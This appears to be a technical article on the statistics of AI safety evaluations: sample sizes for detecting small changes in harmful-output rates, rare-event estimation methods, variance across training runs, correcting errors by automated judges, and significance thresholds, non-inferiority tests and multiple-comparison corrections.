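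With ten responses to each of 100 prompts, the Beta-binomial model described earlier gives a probability of about 23% that a test finds no harmful responses. The 100 prompts may include none of the few that draw most of the harmful responses. If the evaluators then apply the rule of three to all 1,000 responses, they will report a 95% upper limit of 0.3%. Under this model, that limit would be too low in at least 23% of tests.

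| Way of calculating the limit after no failures on 100 prompts with ten responses each | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| Treat all 1,000 responses as independent | 0.3% |
| Beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Divide the responses by the design effect of 5.5, then apply the rule of three | 1.6% |
| Count only the 100 prompts | 3.0% |

Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because the result contains no information about how failures cluster. They can take the correlation from earlier models or report the limit for several values. Counting only prompts is safe for any correlation if the prompts are independent draws.

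Related prompts have a similar effect. In a test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts, grouped into 40 families of 25, a correlation of 0.1 within families raises the probability of no failures from 0.7% to about 8%.

Published results often leave out the details needed for these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results from AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts each. In a Gemini report, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's difficulty. The audit also notes that readers can't tell whether "0%" means zero failures if the developer omits the total and the rounding rule. For example, four failures in 1,000 round to 0%.

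### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Evaluators can estimate rare risks with fewer responses if they make further assumptions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. Anthropic's summary of the paper compares this to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface.

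They estimate each prompt's rate *p* and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a rate above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a rate above one in 10,000. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 has a rate above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a rate above 1.7%.

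Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they predicted the highest rate among 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time.

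Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate from the model's token probabilities. A smaller experiment sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method gives no margin of error, and it assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, which may not hold if attackers adapt.

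### Making harmful responses more common

Angell and colleagues estimate the rate of harmful responses to a single prompt with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. If 100 of 500 responses are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, the estimate is 0.02%.

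They found that this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate rates around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that it also requires examples of the harmful behaviour to build the altered model.

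Importance sampling can fail if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful response that the original model produces. Most estimates will then be too low, with an occasional very high one when such a response appears. Yang and colleagues train the altered model without needing examples of the failure. They tested this method on small models with events as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

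In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause many partly written responses at intervals, group them by how likely they seem to become harmful, and continue more copies of the likelier ones. Adjusting the weight of each copy keeps the estimate unbiased. They compared this method with importance sampling on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 samples per run. The table shows the error in the average of five runs. The last column shows the standard error that ordinary sampling would have with the same number of responses.

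| Harm category | Rate in 10,000 ordinary responses | Error, importance sampling | Error, weighted ensemble | Standard error, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

At rates of a few percent, ordinary sampling would probably have been more accurate than either method. The weighted ensemble matches the accuracy of ordinary sampling only at 0.25%, where the reference rate has a standard error of about 20%. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that the advantage of importance sampling grows as failures become rarer.

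To estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with a harmful request, Pernice and Aranguri blend its next-token scores with those of a copy whose refusals have been disabled, and measure how often several blends comply. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend the line to the original. The method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. They do not report the error in the estimated rates, and they caution that the straight line may not hold for other models.

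### Comparing rare rates before and after training

These methods can detect large changes in the rate of a rare failure, but modest improvements are much harder to detect. If each model's estimated rate has a standard error of 30% of its value, the ratio of the two rates has a standard error of about 42%. The rate would then have to fall by about 70% for a test to detect the change with 80% power. Forecasts from the riskiest prompts are even less precise, and they predict the failure rate of the worst prompt rather than the average rate.

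Averaging over many prompts reduces random error, but training can also change the bias. If training leaves only unusual kinds of harmful response, an altered model may miss more of them than it did before, which would look like a safety gain. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, in small models, some estimators often return exactly zero for the rarest events, while another tends to overestimate. A developer whose estimate falls to zero after training would wrongly conclude that the harm had disappeared. Developers can detect some of this bias by comparing the estimates with ordinary sampling on prompts where both models fail often enough.

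Even with precise rates for each prompt, the choice of prompts remains a source of uncertainty. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million tries. For the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings, they estimated that it would do so 19% of the time. One such wording adds more to an average than thousands of prompts with rates near one in a million combined.

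The number of responses sampled per prompt can reverse a comparison between two models. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B when few responses were sampled per request, but to more requests after about 1,000 responses per request. Safety training could likewise remove frequent failures on some prompts while adding rare ones on others. This is another reason to compare failure rates rather than the share of prompts with any failure.

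## Variation from training runs and from judges

Adding prompts reduces the error from the choice of prompts and the randomness of responses, but not the error from training only one model with each method or the error from a judge that makes different mistakes on the two models. Either of these last two errors can be larger than a half-point safety gain.

### Training runs as a source of variance

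Suppose a developer trains *R* models with an old safety method and *R* with a new one, then gives all of them the same *n* prompts. The variance of the measured gain is

Var(gain) = (σ<sub>old</sub>² + σ<sub>new</sub>²) / *R* + *V* / *n*

Here σ<sub>old</sub> and σ<sub>new</sub> are the standard deviations of the true harmful-output rate across runs of each method, and *V* is the variance each prompt contributes, as in the sample-size formula. With unlimited prompts, only the second term disappears.

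If σ is 0.3 percentage points for both methods and the developer trains one model with each, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.42 points. The comparison can then detect only gains of about 1.2 points or more with 80% power, however many prompts it uses. Detecting a half-point gain with the same power requires a standard error of 0.18 points, which takes six runs per method even with unlimited prompts, assuming the developer already knows σ. A developer who has to estimate σ from the same runs needs seven runs per method, because a t-test has a higher threshold for significance when there are few runs.

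When σ is known, extra runs can replace many prompts. The table assumes one response per prompt from each run, an intra-prompt correlation of 0.5, an improvement that lowers every prompt's rate by a quarter, and runs that differ only in their overall rate.

| Runs per method | Prompts needed for the half-point gain | Responses per method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | no number is enough | – |
| 6 | 20,500 | 123,000 |
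| 8 | 3,200 | 25,600 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| 20 | 690 | 13,700 |

The first term matters for the claim that a method makes models safer, but not for the claim that a particular model is safer, which is only about models that already exist.

If every run starts from the same pretrained model, and the developer compares the results with that model before safety training, only the trained models vary. Three runs are then enough if σ is known, or about five if it isn't. The conclusion applies only to that starting model.

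Averaging over several checkpoints (saved versions) of one training run does not replace repeating the run. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified and found a difference of 1.7 standard errors using one answer per question. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. But consecutive checkpoints share nearly all of their training, so the averaging reduced the noise in the answers without showing whether a repeated run would give the same result.

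### How far apart repeated runs land

*Fine-tuning* on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals, by an amount that varies from run to run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness scores of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of that range comes from the random sampling of responses. The model was far more harmful after every run than before fine-tuning, so a single run would have revealed the main effect, but it could not have shown a difference of a few points between two datasets.

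*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained the larger Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using two seeds for each of three training recipes. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe responses differed by at most 2.3 points, and the rate of refusing harmless questions on one test differed by as much as 8 points. These are the largest gaps among many comparisons, so typical gaps are smaller. Two seeds also give a very imprecise estimate of σ. If the rates are normally distributed, a 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two runs extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

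### Chang and colleagues' 150 models

Chang and colleagues ran the largest study of this variation. They started with 75 base models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes (different ways of choosing and filtering pretraining text). They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between per-prompt non-refusal rates and corrected it for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt.

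| What the two models have in common | Correlation of per-prompt rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a new post-training seed | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, but pretrained again | 0.844 |
| The same data, with a new pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Only the safety training | 0.779 |

A model's particular pretraining run therefore affects which jailbreaks work on it much more than its data does. In the second row, which comes from a single data recipe, the seed fixed the starting weights and the order of the data. Small differences in the processors' arithmetic still produced a substantially different model, so recording the seed does not make a pretraining run repeatable.

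The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in the average rate at which models fail to refuse, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. They also depend on the judge. With a different judge, the data recipe's share was only 23%.

In percentage points, the standard deviation was 2.7 between base models of the same recipe and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Random sampling of responses added just 0.15. If an evaluator tests *B* base models with *S* post-training seeds each, the variance of the recipe's average is

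2.7² / *B* + 2.1² / (*BS*)

| Base models | Standard error with one post-training seed each | With two | With four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

With a single model, the standard error is still 3.44 points after more than 64,000 responses. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model of each, the ranking was the reverse of the ranking by six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 12 base models.

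Repeating only the safety training takes about 30 GPU-hours per model, compared with about 745 for pretraining. But two base models with one post-training seed each give a smaller standard error than one base model with four seeds, because extra seeds don't reduce the variance that comes from the base model.

These figures come from models that failed to refuse about half the time, so they cannot be applied directly to a harmful-output rate of 2%. If training runs varied by the same amount on the logit scale, the 3.44 points would become about 0.27 points at a rate of 2%, and the 2.1 points from post-training alone would become about 0.17. The assumed σ of 0.3 points is therefore plausible, but this is an extrapolation. All 150 models have at most 1 billion parameters, and training runs of much larger models could vary more or less.

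### What this does to paired comparisons

Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed only to the extent that the same prompts are difficult for both models. The earlier calculation assumed that training lowers every per-prompt rate by the same proportion, which gives a correlation of 1 between the rates before and after training. Chang and colleagues' correlations show what happens when the correlation is lower.

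They also repeated the safety training on some of the same base models with different public safety data. Two models trained from the same base model, one on each kind of safety data, had a correlation of only 0.558. The table applies each correlation to the fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

| Correlation of per-prompt rates | Prompts, one response each | Prompts, ten responses each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,200 | 790 |
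| 0.984 | 6,300 | 860 |
| 0.811 | 7,000 | 1,660 |
| 0.558 | 8,200 | 2,830 |

A low correlation matters most when the evaluator samples many responses per prompt. With a correlation of 0.558 and ten responses per prompt, the test needs more than three times as many prompts as originally calculated.

That correlation may be unusually low. It comes from comparing two safety-trained models rather than one model before and after training, and nearly all of the drop came from one source of prompts, WildJailbreak. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, but the replacement data did not. On jailbreaks from HarmBench, the correlation was 0.821. Pairing is still worthwhile in every row.

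### What judge errors cost

A judge that makes the same kinds of mistake on both models shrinks the measured gain and adds noise. If it catches a share *s* of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, a model with a true harmful-output rate *p* has a measured rate of

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful responses (*s*) and 1% of safe ones (*f*). True harm rates of 2.0% and 1.5% are then measured as 2.78% and 2.34%, and the gain shrinks from 0.5 to 0.445 percentage points. Detecting it in an unpaired test takes about 19,750 prompts per model instead of 10,800. Most of the increase comes from false alarms, because safe responses outnumber harmful ones by about fifty to one. Missed harms alone would raise the number to 12,000, and false alarms alone would raise it to 17,000.

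Published checks of judges often make *s* and *f* hard to find. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 270 responses and reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. These rates are 26 and 10 errors divided by all 270 responses, but the formula uses shares of the harmful and safe responses separately. The reported precision, the proportion of flagged responses that were harmful, implies that only about 75 responses were safe, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe responses and missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

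*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that take audio input, reports how its judge classified 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of 314 safe responses (14%) as harmful and missed 3 of 186 harmful ones.

If a judge missed 13% of harmful responses and flagged 13% of harmless ones, the running example would need more than 140,000 prompts per model. That number is probably too high, because both checks included many harmful or borderline responses, while most responses in a test with a 2% harm rate are plain refusals, which a judge should rarely flag. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on responses like those in the actual test.

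### Rewording the judge's instructions

Before estimating error rates, evaluators have to decide what the judge should count as harmful, and small changes in the wording of its instructions can substantially change its verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The versions varied in whether they told the judge to assess a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used every version to judge six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests.

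For DeepSeek V3, the harmful-output rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on the same responses. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their structure or persona changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. With 400 independent prompts and a rate of 25%, the ordinary standard error is about 2.2 points, so a conventional error bar would not reflect this variation. Wording had the largest effect on copyright requests, where the rate over all models changed by 39.6 points, and no effect on harassment requests.

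Using the same wording for both models removes only part of the problem, because the gap between them still depends on which wording is used. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both had a rate of 3.9% with one version, but their rates were 5.2% and 17.7% with another. Across all 12 versions, the gap had a standard deviation of about 4 points. A developer could likewise find a large safety gain or none depending on the wording, and testing more prompts would only make the estimate for that wording more precise.

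Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording is most accurate. Evaluators can calculate the gain under several reasonable wordings and report the range. If they want a single figure, they need people to label some of the responses.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, inverts the formula for the measured rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates as

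corrected rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the running example, (2.78% − 1%) / 0.89 recovers the original 2.0%. If the judge has the same error rates on both models and the evaluators know them, the correction divides both the measured gain and its standard error by 0.89. This restores the size of the gain but leaves the P value unchanged, so it doesn't recover the power lost to the judge's errors.

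In practice, evaluators have to estimate *s* and *f* from human labels, which adds variance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for this variance. As the number of judged responses grows without limit, the interval's width comes to depend only on the number of human labels.

Prediction-powered inference instead takes the judge's rate on all responses and subtracts the average amount by which the judge exceeded the human labels on a random sample. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the basic version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ has the smallest possible variance for harmful-or-not labels. The table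 applies their formulas to the half-point gain, assuming unlimited judged responses, separate labels for each model and an unpaired comparison.

| Method | Human-labelled responses needed per model |
|---|---|
| People label everything, with no judge | 10,800 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7,200 |
| PPI++ | 4,900 |

Even a judge that catches 90% of harms and flags only 1% of safe responses therefore reduces the human work by little more than half. Evaluators can reduce this work further by sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately and dividing the labels between them by Neyman allocation, in which case about 1,800 labels per model are enough in theory. But roughly 1,400 of those labels would go to unflagged responses, only two or three of which would be harmful, so the usual normal approximation would be unreliable.

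Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen despite its larger variance, because it still works when the proportion of harmful responses differs between the labelled sample and the test set, provided *s* and *f* are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the proportions differ. Evaluators can avoid this bias by drawing the labelled sample at random from the test responses.

A simpler correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision. Chang and colleagues use it, as does *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges on jailbroken responses. Using the same precision for both models can distort a comparison, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer. In the running example, precision is 65% before training and 58% after, so applying 65% to both models would give a gain of 0.29 points instead of 0.5.

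*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that errors in human labels also carry through into the judge's estimated error rates, and that correcting for them requires knowing how often the labellers are wrong. In one of Chang and colleagues' checks, two authors labelled 1,200 responses. They disagreed on 152 over whether the response was a refusal or a harmless form of compliance, and the same author chose "refusal" in 145 of those cases. More labels from the same two people would not have removed such a consistent difference.

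### False gains that become more significant

Safety training changes a model's style as well as its behaviour, and the judge's error rates can change with it. Suppose the true harmful-output rate stays at 2.0%, but the trained model refuses more bluntly, so the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its safe responses instead of 1%. The measured rate falls from 2.78% to 2.29%. This false gain of 0.49 points is almost the same size as the real gain in the running example. Adding more prompts shrinks the standard error but does not reduce the false gain.

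| Prompts per model | Chance of a significant gain when nothing has improved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 34% |
| 20,000 | 88% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% |

Correcting both models with the same estimates of *s* and *f* makes the false gain slightly larger, at 0.55 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels showed it as 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did considerably better with Qwen's. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly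 put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each model, with an interval for the difference between the models. A large difference is a reason not to use the same correction for both models, but a non-significant difference does not make a shared correction safe. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet both the raw labels and the shared correction showed a significant difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

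The same thing can happen when judges rate harm instead of correctness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which starting a response with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, and safety training often teaches models to apologise when they refuse. In the paper's own tests, four safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This result exaggerates how bad the judges are on ordinary responses, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, and they rejected most of those flags.

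Chang and colleagues' labels suggest such a difference between two of their models. The judge gave both a non-refusal rate of 49.3%, but the rates based on human labels were 26.7% and 33.9%. With fewer than 300 responses per model, the difference could be due to chance.

*SARSteer* argues that its judge's errors can only have understated the defence's benefit, because nearly all were false alarms. That follows if false alarms were equally common with and without the defence. But the published counts combine the two conditions, so they cannot rule out that the defence mainly reduced false alarms. Separate counts for each condition would settle this, and the labellers had already labelled the responses without knowing which condition each came from.

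Having people check the flagged responses takes little work and can catch this kind of false gain. In the example with 20,000 prompts per model, the judge would flag about 556 responses before training and 458 after. Labelling all of them would reveal about 360 harmful responses in each group, and the gain would disappear.

That check would not reveal a judge that misses more harm after training. If the share of harmful responses the judge catches fell from 90% to 65%, an unchanged model would also appear to improve by half a percentage point. The harmful share of unflagged responses would rise from 0.2% to 0.7%. Labelling 1,000 unflagged responses per model would turn up about two harmful ones before training and seven after, too few to be sure of a difference.

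## Stricter significance thresholds and multiple comparisons

The sample sizes so far assume a significance threshold of 5%. A stricter threshold produces fewer false discoveries, but the evaluation then needs more prompts or misses more real gains. The choice matters most when a developer tries many training methods, because some useless ones will look helpful by chance and the best-scoring one will usually look better than it is.

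### The price of a stricter threshold

A measured gain must exceed 2.81 standard errors to be significant at a threshold of 0.5%, compared with 1.96 at 5%. The true gain must therefore be 3.65 standard errors for 80% power, instead of 2.80. This needs 1.7 times as many prompts as the 5% threshold, by the sample-size formula, and a threshold of 0.1% needs 2.2 times as many. The table applies this calculation to the fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

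| Threshold | Prompts per model, unpaired | Prompts, paired | Power with 10,800 prompts, unpaired | Average measured gain among significant results, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,800 | 6,200 | 80% | 0.56 points |
| 1% | 16,100 | 9,200 | 59% | 0.62 points |
| 0.5% | 18,300 | 10,500 | 50% | 0.64 points |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 13,400 | 31% | 0.70 points |

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 training methods with 10,800 prompts per model. Ten of the methods produce the half-point gain and 90 do nothing. At the 5% threshold, the laboratory should expect 8 true discoveries and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of its discoveries are false. At 0.5%, it should expect 5 true discoveries and 0.45 false ones, so 8% are false. About half of the false discoveries are apparent declines, and nobody would adopt those methods. The stricter threshold therefore reduces the expected number of useless methods that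 look like improvements from 2.25 to about 0.2.

### The debate over 0.5%

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed a default P value threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and called results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They argue that a P value of 0.05 is weak evidence because, under reasonable assumptions, the data are only about 2.5 to 3.4 times more probable if there is an effect than if there is none. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and for a P value of 0.005 it is about 14 to 26.

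The example with 100 methods has nine useless methods for every useful one. A method whose result has a P value of exactly 0.05 would have a 22% to 27% chance of being useful. With a P value of exactly 0.005, the chance would be 61% to 74%.

Their other argument concerns the share of discoveries that are false. If a fraction φ of the tested methods do nothing, this share is approximately

αφ / [αφ + power × (1 − φ)]

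Benjamin and colleagues consider a ratio of one real effect to ten false hypotheses plausible for psychology. At that ratio, at least a third of discoveries at the 5% significance threshold are false, even with 100% power. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% reduces that minimum to 5%. They also cite replication attempts in psychology, where 50% of findings with P values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

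In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) reply that no single threshold suits every study. They note that the difference between the two psychology replication rates has a P value of 0.015, which is only "suggestive" by the proposed standard. The difference could also have arisen because researchers adjusted their analyses until P fell just below 0.05. The share of discoveries that are false also depends on how many tested hypotheses are true, and nobody has representative data on that. If half of the 100 methods worked, only 6% of discoveries at the 5% threshold would be false.

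They also warn that a stricter threshold increases the upward bias in published effects, as the last column of the table shows. When fewer results reach significance, chance has inflated those that do by more. Benjamin and colleagues would avoid this by using larger samples, and with 18,300 prompts per model the average significant gain falls back to about 0.55 points. Lakens and colleagues reply that larger studies leave less money for repeating earlier ones.

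The two groups disagree less about safety decisions than this suggests. Benjamin and colleagues describe their threshold as a standard of evidence and explicitly say it is not one for policy action. It could apply to a paper that announces a new training method, but not to a developer's decision about whether to use the method on the next model.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs of mistakes

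Lakens and colleagues would ideally set the threshold by weighing drawbacks and benefits before collecting the data. For a developer, adopting a useless method wastes computing power, may make the model refuse more harmless requests, and may lead the company to relax other safeguards. Discarding a useful method leaves 5,000 avoidable harmful responses per million prompts in the running example.

If every method either produces the half-point gain or does nothing, the developer should adopt a method when

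Bayes factor × prior odds that it works > cost of adopting a useless method / cost of discarding a useful one

The table converts this rule into a P value threshold for an unpaired test with 10,800 prompts per model.

| Relative cost of the mistakes | Best threshold if one method in ten works | Best threshold if half of methods work |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a useless method costs ten times as much | 0.3% | 2.6% |
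| Equal | 2.9% | 16% |
| Discarding a useful method costs ten times as much | 17% | 56% |

A method that takes few resources, does no harm and has a good chance of working is worth adopting even if the evidence for it doesn't meet the usual standard of statistical significance. A significance threshold of 0.5% or less makes sense if few methods work and a false discovery has serious consequences.

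The best threshold also depends on the size of the test. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad and one method in ten works, using four times as many prompts lowers the best threshold from 2.9% to 0.14%. The larger test will almost always produce a very small P value for a real half-point gain, so a P value of 0.03 is more likely to come from a useless method.

These figures depend on the prior odds and on how much harm each kind of error does, and a developer can rarely estimate either to within a factor of two. But a developer who uses 5% by default is also implicitly assuming values for both.

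### Intervals in place of thresholds

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, propose dropping thresholds altogether and treating the P value as a continuous measure, weighed alongside earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and costs and benefits. One of their objections is that the usual null hypothesis, an effect of exactly zero, is rarely plausible. It is implausible for safety training too, because changing a model's weights will nearly always change its harmful-output rate at least slightly.

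With enough prompts, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary trials of a reading app. The app raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations in a trial with 100 pupils per group, and by 0.03 in a trial with 10,000 per group. Both results have a P value of 0.034, but only the first is compatible with a gain worth paying for.

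In the running example, a test with a million prompts per model would have 80% power to detect a fall from 2.0% to about 1.945%. To avoid counting a gain that small as a success, the developer can choose the smallest gain that matters and test against that value instead of zero. If the chosen minimum is 0.2 percentage points and the true gain is 0.5 points, the test has to detect a difference of 0.3 points. An unpaired test then needs about 30,000 prompts per model, compared with 10,800 when testing against zero.

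A confidence interval lets readers compare a gain with the smallest one they consider worthwhile. With 10,800 prompts per model, a measured gain of 0.5 points has a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.85 points. Training probably helped, but the gain could be too small to justify an expensive method. McShane and colleagues also object to using intervals as thresholds, and a developer who checks only whether the 95% interval includes zero is still running a significance test at the 5% level.

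The developer must eventually decide whether to adopt the method, and a rule fixed in advance prevents the developer from choosing a standard that the result meets. Patra and Jha describe a rough consensus along these lines. In 2021, a task force of the American Statistical Association affirmed that thresholds can be appropriate when researchers choose them in context. Patra and Jha conclude that researchers may use justified thresholds for decisions but shouldn't treat them as a measure of scientific importance.

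### Showing that a model did not get worse

Developers often want to show that a new model is no less safe than the old one. A common approach is to test for a difference and accept the new model if any decline is not statistically significant. A stricter threshold makes this check more likely to accept a model that is less safe.

Suppose the harmful-output rate has actually risen from 2.0% to 2.5%. With 10,800 prompts per model, the test will miss this increase about 30% of the time at the 5% significance threshold and 63% of the time at 0.5%. With 1,000 prompts per model, it will miss the increase 89% of the time even at the 5% threshold. If a model passes whenever the test finds no significant increase, a developer can make passing more likely by using fewer prompts.

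A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first fixes a margin, the largest acceptable rise in the rate. The null hypothesis is that the rate rose by at least this margin, and the developer can reject it only if the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below the margin. With a 95% interval, a model whose rate rose by exactly the margin passes only about 2.5% of the time. Under this design, a small test is harder to pass, and a stricter significance threshold protects users by making it less likely that a model with an unacceptable rise passes.

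The number of prompts depends on the margin. The table assumes that the rate is 2.0% for both models and that the developer wants an 80% chance of passing.

| Margin, percentage points | Prompts per model, unpaired |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3,100 |
| 0.5 | 12,300 |
| 0.25 | 49,200 |
| 0.1 | 308,000 |

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which cannot be made on statistical grounds alone. A margin of half a point would allow a quarter more harmful responses. If the developer makes a series of changes and compares each model only with the one before it, several small declines could each fall within the margin but add up to a large one. Comparing every model with the same early version avoids this.

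In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe AI agents that developed training methods to make small open-weight models safer. A method failed the capability check only if the trained model's 95% interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. For two independent results of similar precision, this amounts to a significance threshold of about 0.6%. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass, so passing did not rule out a decline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse.

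The results suggest a real decline. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and every method passed. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, the probability of ten results in the same direction would be about 0.002. The ten results share the same 200 prompts, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger evidence of a loss than any one of them alone.

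A search can also lead to methods that only just pass such a check. In two larger runs, the agents had to avoid making the models refuse harmless requests more often. Both winning models had average over-refusal ratings worse than the limit, and passed only because the lower ends of their intervals reached it.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Safety evaluations often report results for many harm categories, languages or models. If training has no effect in any of ten categories and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% threshold.

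The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.5% for each test. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, however the tests are related. Each test loses as much power as it would under the proposal of Benjamin and colleagues, which also uses a 0.5% threshold.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. The evaluators sort the P values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its limit.

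The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. The evaluators sort the P values from smallest to largest and find the last one that does not exceed its rank times 5% divided by the number of tests. They count that result and every one before it as discoveries. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively related.

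Suppose the five smallest P values in the ten categories are the ones in the table and the other five are above 0.1.

| P value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

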